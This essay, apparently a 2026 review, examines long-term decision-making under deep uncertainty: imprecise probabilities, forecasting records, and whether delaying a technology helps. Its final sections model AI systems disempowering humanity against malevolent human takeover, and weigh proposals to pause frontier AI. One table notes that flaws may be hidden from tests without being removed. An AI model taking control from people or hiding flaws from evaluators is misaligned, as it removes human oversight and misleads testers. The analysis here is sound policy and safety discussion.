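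In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reply that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and that Elga's assumptions about such sequences are too strong. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that Elga has not established his principle of sequential choice. If either reply is right, the problem is Elga's standard for judging a series of choices, and his argument does not rule out imprecise probabilities.

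Money pumps raise a similar problem. A money pump is a sequence of trades that leaves a person worse off even though each trade is acceptable to them. Suppose the government has adopted delay with a compensation fund, which is better than plain delay by 1 on every assignment. It can't rank this policy against going ahead, so it may switch to going ahead. It can't rank going ahead against plain delay either, so it may then switch to plain delay, which it knows is worse than the policy it started with.

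DiGiovanni replies that Johan Gustafsson's (2022) version of this argument depends on decision-tree separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on the options that remain and not on how the person got there. Without that principle, a government that remembers giving up the compensation fund can refuse the last switch. DiGiovanni thinks separability is much less plausible than the premise it is used to refute.

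I would put more weight on a different point, if the purpose is to decide about delay.

 

A minister could therefore make a good case against both arguments. A government avoids every money pump whether it puts the unknown effects at exactly −500 or exactly +500, but it should go ahead in the first case and delay in the second. Even if the government should use one number, it still needs a reason to choose one above −99 to justify delay.

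DiGiovanni objects to precise probabilities mainly because planners have no such reason. In the comments on Tremlett's *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (2026), a critic replied that every belief eventually rests on something we can't give a further reason for. DiGiovanni agreed that some basic beliefs need no deeper support, but an exact probability about the remote effects of a policy is hardly one of them.

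### Deferring to a better-informed self

Another argument against leaving options unranked starts from a principle about deference. If you know that a better-informed version of yourself would not prefer an option, it seems you need not prefer it either. Caspar Hare showed in "Take the Sugar" (2010) that this principle creates a problem for people who cannot compare their options.

Suppose a fair coin has decided which of two sealed letters, one blue and one white, offers Patricia the artist's job and which offers the banker's. Her benefactor then adds $1,000 to the salary in the blue letter, whichever job it is. She should surely choose the blue letter, since each letter is equally likely to contain either job and only the blue one has the extra $1,000. But she knows that if she could read both letters, she would not prefer the blue one, because $1,000 is too little to decide between the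 two jobs, whichever job it was added to.

Hare rejects the deference principle in this form, and Tarsney and colleagues also think it is too strong. It conflicts with stochastic dominance, the widely accepted principle that one gamble is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. Tarsney and colleagues instead use a weaker principle, negative dominance, under which a gamble is not better than another if none of its possible outcomes is at least as good as any possible outcome of the other. Negative dominance allows Patricia to prefer the blue letter, because the artist's job with the extra $1,000 is better than the same job without it.

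The weaker principle still causes trouble when a choice affects two people. Call the second person Paul, and suppose the same coin toss settles both careers:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | Patricia is an artist, Paul a banker | Patricia is a banker, Paul an artist |
| Second | Both are artists, each with an extra $1,000 | Both are bankers |

If the two careers are incomparable, one artist and one banker are neither better nor worse than two artists or two bankers, even with the small bonus. No outcome of the second gamble is at least as good as any outcome of the first, so by negative dominance the second gamble is not better. But each person has an even chance of each career under both gambles, and the artist's career is slightly better under the second. The second gamble is therefore better for both Patricia and Paul, so it is very hard to deny that it is better overall.

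Tarsney and colleagues present this as an argument that the careers are comparable. They think anyone who disagrees should give up negative dominance, and with it the idea that planners should defer to their better-informed selves in such cases. This is a real drawback, but perhaps an acceptable one, because someone who accepts the second gamble can explain the choice by what each person stands to gain, without predicting that anyone will be glad of the result.

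Their argument is about lives that are hard to compare even when we know everything about them, whereas the government's difficulty comes from its probabilities. DiGiovanni replies that, in both cases, principles of deference don't show which option has the better expected consequences, so they can't justify preferring one. Even if the government accepted that it must rank delay against going ahead, it would still not know which to put first.

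### Ruling out options that are never best

The Cluelessness Critiques Competition, which drew 76 essays in August 2026, targeted DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett report that Elliott Thornley won first place. In *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, Thornley (2026) accepts imprecise probabilities for the sake of argument and tries to show that they still rule out some options.

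Suppose you know so little about a claim that you allow probabilities from below 1% to above 99%. You can save one life for certain, bet on the claim and save 100 lives if it is true, or bet against it and save 100 lives if it is false. Neither bet is better than the certain option at every probability you allow. If the probability is 0.5%, for example, betting on the claim saves only half a life in expectation, while betting against it saves 99.5. But at any probability, at least one of the bets is far better than saving one life, so the certain option is never the best.

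Thornley thinks it would be wrong to choose the certain life if consequences were all that mattered. For people who don't share that intuition, he argues that they could toss a fair coin and bet that the claim is true if it lands heads and false if it lands tails. This saves 50 lives in expectation on every assignment, so even the maximality rule ranks it above saving one life. DiGiovanni's own standard therefore seems to justify preferring the coin toss, although he had concluded that nobody can justifiably prefer any action to any other on impartial grounds.

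More generally, given some technical conditions, if an option is not best on any admissible assignment, some random mixture of the other options is better than it on all of them. Thornley concludes that planners should not choose such an option but may choose any option that is uniquely best on at least one assignment.

Suppose the government can also choose a third option, a half-delay, which has half of every effect of delay, known and unknown, and costs an extra 10 to administer. The table gives each option's value relative to going ahead.

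| Unknown effects of delay | Delay | Go ahead | Half-delay | Coin toss between delay and going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −500 | −401 | 0 | −210.5 | −200.5 |
| −99 | 0 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| 0 | 99 | 0 | 39.5 | 49.5 |
| 500 | 599 | 0 | 289.5 | 299.5 |

The half-delay is better than going ahead on some assignments and better than delay on others, so comparing the options in pairs does not rule it out. But it is never the best of the three, and the coin toss is better than it by 10 on every assignment. Thornley's rule therefore excludes the half-delay. The rule permits both delay and going ahead, since each is the single best option on some assignments, so it does not settle the government's original question.

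Real planners may also find it hard to tell which options are never best. Thornley suggested comparing an option with its close neighbours. He doubted that any amount of reflection could lead someone to conclude that giving exactly $5 to the Make-A-Wish Foundation is better than giving $4.99 and better than giving $5.01, and inferred that the $5 gift is never best. A commenter pointed out that the three gifts might be equally good, so the $5 gift could still be among the best options. Thornley conceded that the test fails and instead asked directly whether reflection could lead him to judge an option at least as good as every other, a question he admits is much harder to answer.

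Clifton, one of the judges, liked the argument but thought being best on one assignment is very weak support. An option can meet that standard and be terrible on other assignments, and he would not let it override other moral views. He also doubted that anyone must prefer the coin toss. Before the toss, you prefer it to saving one life for certain. Once the coin has landed, you have either a bet that the claim is true or a bet that it is false, and you prefer neither to saving the one life. You knew this in advance, so your preference for the toss conflicts with deferring to your better-informed self, much as Patricia's preference for the blue letter does.

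Thornley replied that we sometimes do prefer a lottery to each of its results. If you can help either Amy or Bobby, you may have no preference between them and still think it fairer to toss a coin. But the reason for that preference is fairness, which isn't at stake in the choice between the gambles and the certain life. Thornley's stronger reply is that his rule never requires tossing a coin, because a random mixture can't be the single best option on any assignment.

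### Degrees of preference

In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Magnus Vinding (2026) rejects the maximality rule as a complete account of when we have reason to prefer an option. He imagines a group of beings who face torture for life. You can do nothing, or you can take an action whose expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Because of that nanosecond, the maximality rule ranks neither option above the other and permits you to do nothing.

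Vinding also objects to the sudden jumps in the rule's verdicts. In the delay example, raising the foreseeable advantage from 1 to 499 still leaves the government with no verdict, but raising it from 499 to 501 produces a clear preference. He finds it implausible that strong evidence should have no effect until a trivial addition makes it decisive.

His alternative, degrees of preference, uses the comparison of midpoints that favoured thinking first in an earlier example. If neither option is better on every assignment, the full formula is

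degree = (midpoint of A − midpoint of B) ÷ (half-width of A + half-width of B)

The midpoint is halfway between an option's lowest and highest expected values, and the half-width is half the distance between them. If the value of going ahead is set at 0, delay has a midpoint of 99 and a half-width of 500, so delay is better to degree 99 ÷ 500, or about 0.2. A further benefit of 10 would raise this to about 0.22, so slight evidence changes the degree only slightly. The degree reaches 1, a full preference, when the advantage reaches 500.

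Vinding suggests using figures like the 0.2 to decide how strongly to back an option and how much to spend on finding out more. The 0.2 is not a probability that delay is better. Larger stakes hardly change such a figure if the range of unknown effects grows in proportion.

Mogensen, another judge, thought the objections to maximality important but was unsure how to understand the alternative. The maximality rule is for deciding whether to prefer A to B, which seems to call for a yes or a no. A commenter raised the related objection that each assignment in the set is there because the evidence allows it, and that none is an outlier and the midpoint isn't special. Vinding replied that if we can tell plausible assignments from implausible ones, we can probably also tell that some are more plausible than others. That seems right, but his formula uses only the two ends of the range, which are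 likely to be the least plausible.

Clifton objected that the verdict can depend on consequences that are the same under both options. Suppose the value of going ahead is uncertain by 2,000 in either direction, for reasons that apply equally to delay. The difference between the options still runs from −401 to 599, but the half-widths of their ranges are now 2,000 and 2,500, so the degree falls from 0.2 to about 0.02. In other cases, shared consequences can reverse the verdict. Vinding replied that this may not be a defect if the comparison is supposed to depend on the range of each option's total value. But a planner who only wants to know what difference the choice makes would find it hard to accept that shared consequences affect the verdict.

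Clifton's earlier objection about vague limits also applies to delay. If the unknown effects might subtract 700 instead of 500, the formula would very slightly favour going ahead. In a comment on Vinding's essay, DiGiovanni wrote that he sees no reason to think the upper end of such a range is either further from zero than the lower end or closer to it. Vinding agreed that some comparisons will stay unclear, but expects far fewer of them than under maximality. He would look for pairs of strategies that differ greatly in how well the evidence supports them, and a difference of 99 within a range of 1,000 may be too small.

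Tremlett had also announced a separate prize of up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or an original solution as promising as bracketing. The judges declined to award it, and it remains open. Aldred and Tremlett report that the winning essays had not significantly changed the judges' minds, but this is limited evidence about the strength of the critiques because DiGiovanni was himself one of the three judges.

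### Verdicts as the advantage grows

The table compares the rules for foreseeable advantages of 1, 99 and 600. In every case, going ahead has a value of 0 and people now alive lose 1 from delay. The first two rows use a single estimate of the unknown effects, and the others use the range from −500 to +500. In the last row, the government sets aside any group whose overall prospects it cannot compare. When the advantage is 600, it can compare future people's prospects, so it includes them.

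| Rule | Advantage of 1 | Advantage of 99 | Advantage of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown effects cancel exactly | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| Unknown effects estimated at −200 | Go ahead | Go ahead | Delay |
| Maximality | No verdict | No verdict | Delay |
| Thornley's rule | Either is permitted | Either is permitted | Delay |
| Vinding's degrees | Delay, to degree 0.002 | Delay, to degree 0.2 | Delay, fully |
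| Bracketing by beneficiary | Go ahead | Go ahead | Delay |

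## How well people foresee what prevents catastrophe

The government's advantage of 99 comes from a forecast that delay would lower the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9%. If nobody can make such forecasts better than chance, the 99 is uninformative, and it hardly matters how large an advantage has to be.

### Forecasts over 25 years

Few long-range forecasts can be scored for accuracy. In *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) found that older forecasts are often too vague to judge true or false. Even a precise forecast may become impossible to check, for example if governments stop keeping reliable figures on its subject.

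The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected precise forecasts about world politics from 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. One set of questions was about which countries would test a nuclear weapon and openly declare that they had one. Another, asked only in 1997, was about which borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The forecasters gave probabilities for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and the longest forecasts that can be scored so far ran until 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports how they turned out.

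The table shows their average Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The last column shows the score for forecasting the true average rate of change for every country, a rate nobody could have known in advance.

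| Question | Specialists | Other forecasters | Always predicting no change | Using the true average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
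| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the declarations that happened and 9% to those that didn't. Specialists on borders did no better than anyone else, but both groups beat the simple rules.

These results are evidence against the claim that nobody can foresee anything about politics a generation ahead. But the nuclear specialists' success depends on only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, and India had already exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and they attribute the success to easy questions in a calm period of history.

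The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the next ten years, the nuclear specialists' average estimate was 5% and the others' was 13%. No one used a nuclear weapon, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse on their combined 10- and 25-year forecasts, with 0.85 against the others' 0.73 (lower is better).

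We can't tell from a single history which group was closer to the truth. If the real risk had been 5% a year, the world would still have had about a 28% chance of getting through 25 years without a nuclear war. Both groups put the chance at about 40% for the next hundred years, so knowing who forecast better before 2022 doesn't help us choose between their longer-term views.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

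In a 2022 tournament, 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts on particular threats, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Karger (2023) reports in *Forecasting existential risks* that they disagreed widely about the long-term risks and that arguing with one another hardly brought their views closer.

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), superforecasters and experts both expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts had given 8.6%. Both groups were too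 optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 or less per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that nothing will change, or a rule that current trends will continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that persisted. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no more accurate than the rule that trends will continue.

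For long-term planning, it matters more that accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the long-term risks. If the most accurate forecasters had agreed that the risk of extinction was high, or that it was low, planners would have had some reason to believe them. So far, planners have little evidence about whom to believe.

Neither study measured anyone's success in improving the far future. The forecasters predicted what would happen, whereas the government needs to know what difference its choice would make, and it will see only the outcome of the option it chooses. Even if someone could rerun history, distinguishing a 9% risk from a 10% risk by the usual statistical standards would take roughly 13,500 runs with delay and as many without. The government therefore has to estimate the effect from knowledge of how delay would reduce the danger.

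Some critics of DiGiovanni point out that international politics is also complicated, and that good forecasters beat chance without tracing every cause. He answers that these forecasters are predicting variations on familiar events. In *AMA*, a question session on the EA Forum (Tremlett and DiGiovanni, 2026), he added that even if AI made forecasts over a few years much more accurate, he would not expect forecasts of the far future to become precise enough to compare plans. His doubt is reasonable, but it applies more strongly to the quality of life in a million years than to the risk of nuclear war in the next fifty years.

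### The altruist of 1800

Planners may do better to pursue broad aims than to predict particular events. Tomasik (2013), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, imagines someone in 1800 who wants to do as much good as possible. This person could not have foreseen nuclear weapons or computers, but might have guessed correctly that it was important to promote world peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom, and institutions that benefit everyone. If these were close to the best aims in 1800, they may be among the best today.

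DiGiovanni thinks this is weak evidence. Peace and reflection would have helped people over the two centuries after 1800 because human welfare still depended mainly on social and economic forces, and on bodies much like those people had in 1800. But if the value of the future depends on what AI systems do after they have spread through space, quite different causes may determine it, and relying on what worked before could mislead us.

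He also doubts the record is as good as it looks. Ambitious philosophical ideas inspired some twentieth-century dictators, and stable societies built factory farms. Someone who counts the suffering of farmed animals may not think the past two centuries went well.

Another weakness of the example is that nobody in it made a forecast. Tomasik chose the altruist's aims after seeing what happened. Real people in 1800 who cared about the future had many other aims, including religious missions and the expansion of empires. Greaves and MacAskill similarly imagine planners in the Middle Ages, who might well have overlooked the value of science and tried to spread Christianity by force.

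The importance of DiGiovanni's reply depends on what the planner wants to know. A government trying to avoid extinction over the next two centuries faces a problem on much the same timescale as the altruist's, so past experience of what makes wars less likely is relevant. That experience is little help in judging whether humanity, if it survives, would have a good future over the following million years. In the delay example, the 10% and 9% relate to the first problem and the 10,000 to the second.

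### Simple rules

Planners could also follow a simple rule instead of trying to estimate remote effects. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) defend this approach for ordinary decisions in *Heuristics for clueless agents*. If people had to work out the long-term effects of everything they did, they would either be unable to decide or have no time for anything else. Thorstad and Mogensen distinguish doing the right thing from deciding in a sensible way, and argue that it is often sensible to use a heuristic, a simple procedure that leaves out much of the relevant information.

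Leaving out information can make a judgment more accurate. For example, a policy might have one well-understood benefit and ten independent side effects, each as likely to be good as bad.

- If each side effect is typically worth 10 units, a planner who ignores them all will misjudge the total by about 32 units (10 × √10).
- If the planner tries to estimate each one and is typically wrong by 50, the errors add up to about 158 units (50 × √10).

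Here the simple rule is about five times as accurate. But if the side effects are typically worth 100 units each, ignoring them gives an error of about 316, and the rough estimates are more accurate. The simple rule works best when the effects it leaves out are smaller than the errors people would make in estimating them.

In *Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, DiGiovanni asks why rules that work on ordinary problems should also work for the far future. Defenders of these rules sometimes answer that each extra step in an argument is another chance for it to fail. On this view, the most important effects are those with the simplest explanations, and planners already know about most of them.

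DiGiovanni replies that complicated effects may matter more in total than simple ones because there are so many of them. Suppose each extra step halves the probability of an effect but triples the number of possible effects, all of the same size. The two-step effects then have 1.5 times the total weight of the one-step effects, and the three-step effects have 2.25 times. The good and bad effects might still cancel out, but a planner who relies on this needs a reason to expect it, and the simple rule doesn't provide one.

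A rule can still be useful for reasons unrelated to remote effects. "Don't start fights with strangers" saves time and protects the people nearby. But a law to delay a technology is not an everyday decision, and a government that has years to study it can't cite lack of time as a reason to rely on a rule.

### Discoveries that reverse a plan's apparent value

DiGiovanni's empirical premise rests partly on past discoveries that made promising plans look harmful. He expects today's plans to have similar undiscovered flaws. Ben West asked him for the clearest example during his session with Tremlett.

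He suggested campaigns against eating beef, the example West also uses in his essay on unawareness. If people replace even a tenth of the beef they give up with chicken, farmers raise more than ten extra chickens for each steer spared. Someone who only wanted to reduce suffering on farms could reasonably stop supporting these campaigns and oppose them, though they would still reduce greenhouse gas emissions.

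This is a real reversal, but West doubts it shows that people were unaware of the problem. He remembers people discussing it when he joined the effective altruism movement, and he thinks he first read about it in a 2007 essay by Tomasik. Campaigners who missed it could have found it by asking what people would eat instead.

DiGiovanni's second example is the early effort to warn people that advanced AI could cause extinction. The warnings may have made people more careful, but they may also have attracted talent and money to building the technology. West replies that people knew about this danger too. Bostrom named it "attention hazard" in 2011, and in 2015 someone told West that an institute known for such warnings was doing more harm than good for this reason. DiGiovanni answers that people had only a rough idea of the danger and took it less seriously because they couldn't see the specific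 ways it might happen.

That may well be true, but nobody has shown that the warnings did more harm than good. They also encouraged AI safety research, and companies might have built the technology just as quickly without them. So this example supports the claim that a plan's value can become less clear, but not the stronger claim that it reversed.

A commenter, mal_graham, pointed to the Chinese alchemists who discovered gunpowder while looking for a way to live forever, and who could hardly have imagined modern war. Of the three examples, this one best illustrates unawareness. It is harder to say what it shows about reversals, because someone else would probably have discovered gunpowder later, and we would need to know how history would have gone without it in the meantime. West also thinks such cases are less impressive than they seem, because studies of the lasting effects of historical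 events generally find weaker effects than people expect.

Some defenders of long-term planning reply that critics speak of thousands of considerations on each side but never list them. They think anyone who seriously tries to list the important ones will end up with a manageable number. West's experience fits this. He says people often talked about finding some overlooked consideration that would change everything when he joined the movement, but recent discussions are mostly more precise versions of those from 2016. He admits this could be because people are bad at looking, or because the next big surprise hasn't come yet.

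The chance that today's verdict on a plan matches the final one depends heavily on how many surprises are still to come. Suppose each surprise has an independent 20% chance of reversing the verdict. Two reversals restore the original verdict, so the chance of a match after *n* surprises is ½ × (1 + 0.6<sup>*n*</sup>).

| Surprises still to come | Chance that today's verdict is also the final one |
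|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 61% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 50.3% |

If the list of considerations is nearly complete, past reversals are a reason for caution but not for giving up. If ten more surprises remain, each with a 20% chance of reversing the verdict, today's verdict is only 50.3% likely to be right. A planner who uses exact probabilities could still act on it, provided the plan would do as much good if the verdict is right as harm if it is wrong. But this requires confidence in the 20% figure. If the true figure is 50%, a single surprise is enough to make today's verdict as likely to be wrong as right.

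The three examples are too few to estimate the figure, and DiGiovanni picked the first two because they illustrate his point. A fair estimate would need a list of plans people wrote down before anyone knew how they would turn out, including those that worked as intended.

### Preventing AI systems from taking control

Much of the recent literature discusses efforts to stop AI systems from permanently disempowering people. DiGiovanni thinks preventing such a lock-in is, in theory, one of the best candidates for a plan with foreseeable long-term benefits. The lock-in could happen within years, so planners don't have to predict centuries of history to influence it, and its effects would last.

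He uses a toy model to show what could still go wrong. There are three possible futures. Benevolent people may guide civilisation, AI systems may disempower everyone, or someone malevolent may take control. Call the values of these futures *B*, *D* and *M*, and assume that *B* is higher than *D* and *D* is higher than *M*. The effort moves 10 percentage points of probability from disempowerment to the benevolent future. It also moves 1 point from disempowerment to the malevolent future, perhaps because people who can control AI systems can use them to rule everyone else. The change in expected value is

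0.10 × (*B* − *D*) − 0.01 × (*D* − *M*)

This is positive only if *D* − *M* is less than 10 × (*B* − *D*). So the effort helps only if the malevolent future is less than ten times as far below disempowerment as the benevolent future is above it. For example, suppose the benevolent future is better than disempowerment by 10,000:

| How much worse the malevolent future is than disempowerment | Gain from the benevolent future | Loss from the malevolent future | Total |
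|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 150,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | −500 |

The planner in this model knows exactly how the effort changes the probabilities, including that it is ten times as likely to lead to the better future as to the worse one. DiGiovanni argues that this may not be enough. If the planner knows only that the malevolent future is worse than disempowerment by between 10,000 and 150,000, the total could be anything from −500 to 900.

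The value of disempowerment matters too. Let the benevolent future be worth 10,000 and an empty universe be worth 0.

| Value of disempowerment | The effort helps if the malevolent future is worth more than |
|---|---|
| −5,000 | −155,000 |
| 0 | −100,000 |
| 5,000 | −45,000 |
| 9,000 | −1,000 |

If you think AI systems would build a civilisation almost as good as ours, then even a mildly bad dictatorship is enough to make the effort harmful. If you think they would build nothing of value, the malevolent future would have to be ten times as bad as the benevolent one is good. That is possible if someone fills the universe with suffering on purpose, or if extreme suffering counts for far more than extreme happiness. But most tyrants want power, and cause suffering to get or keep it. So for planners who don't give suffering much more weight than happiness and see little value in disempowerment,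 I think the condition on values is quite likely to hold.

The figures of 10 and 1 are harder to defend, because nobody has controlled systems much more capable than people, and the same research may help both careful and ruthless governments. If the effort instead moved 2 points each to the benevolent and malevolent futures, it would help only if the malevolent future was no further below disempowerment than the benevolent one was above it. Planners therefore have a good reason to look for ways to prevent an AI takeover that don't also make it easier for a small group to seize power.

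### The 2026 proposals to slow AI

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to slow automated AI development. In November, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made more detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause but suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

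Some effects of such a wait are foreseeable. Testers would have more time to examine each model before work on the next one began, and people would wait longer for the benefits of later models. There is no equally plausible way that abolishing the wait would give testers more time.

The dispute is about what follows from this:

| Possible effect | Why people can reasonably disagree |
|---|---|
| Testers find a dangerous flaw in time | Some flaws may appear only after long use, or in situations that nobody tests |
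| Companies fix the flaw | They may not know how, or may hide it from the tests without removing it |
| A rival catches up | This depends on how far behind it is and whether it has to wait too |
| Other countries slow down as well | They may welcome an agreement or see a chance to get ahead |
| The rules protect the largest companies | Smaller companies may find them harder to afford, but lawmakers could exempt them |

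David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the last objection when he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that an industry was shaping the rules to suit itself. Anthropic would be among the companies to gain if he is right, but its gain wouldn't show whether the plan would make catastrophe less likely.

The effect on rivals is partly foreseeable. If one company waits and its rival doesn't, the wait can only help the rival catch up. How much that matters depends on the size of the lead. If both companies otherwise work at the same speed, two 90-day waits would use up almost all of a six-month lead, but about a sixth of a three-year lead.

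The toy model shows why this could decide whether waiting helps. Suppose waiting moves 2 percentage points of probability from disempowerment to the benevolent future, but also moves half a point from disempowerment to the malevolent one because a ruthless government gains ground. Waiting then helps only if the loss in going from disempowerment to the malevolent future is less than four times the gain in going from disempowerment to the benevolent one. If an international agreement cut that half point to a tenth of a point, the limit would rise to twenty times. The signatories of the July letter asked for an international effort, and the case for slowing down is much stronger if rival governments would join that effort and inspectors could verify their compliance.
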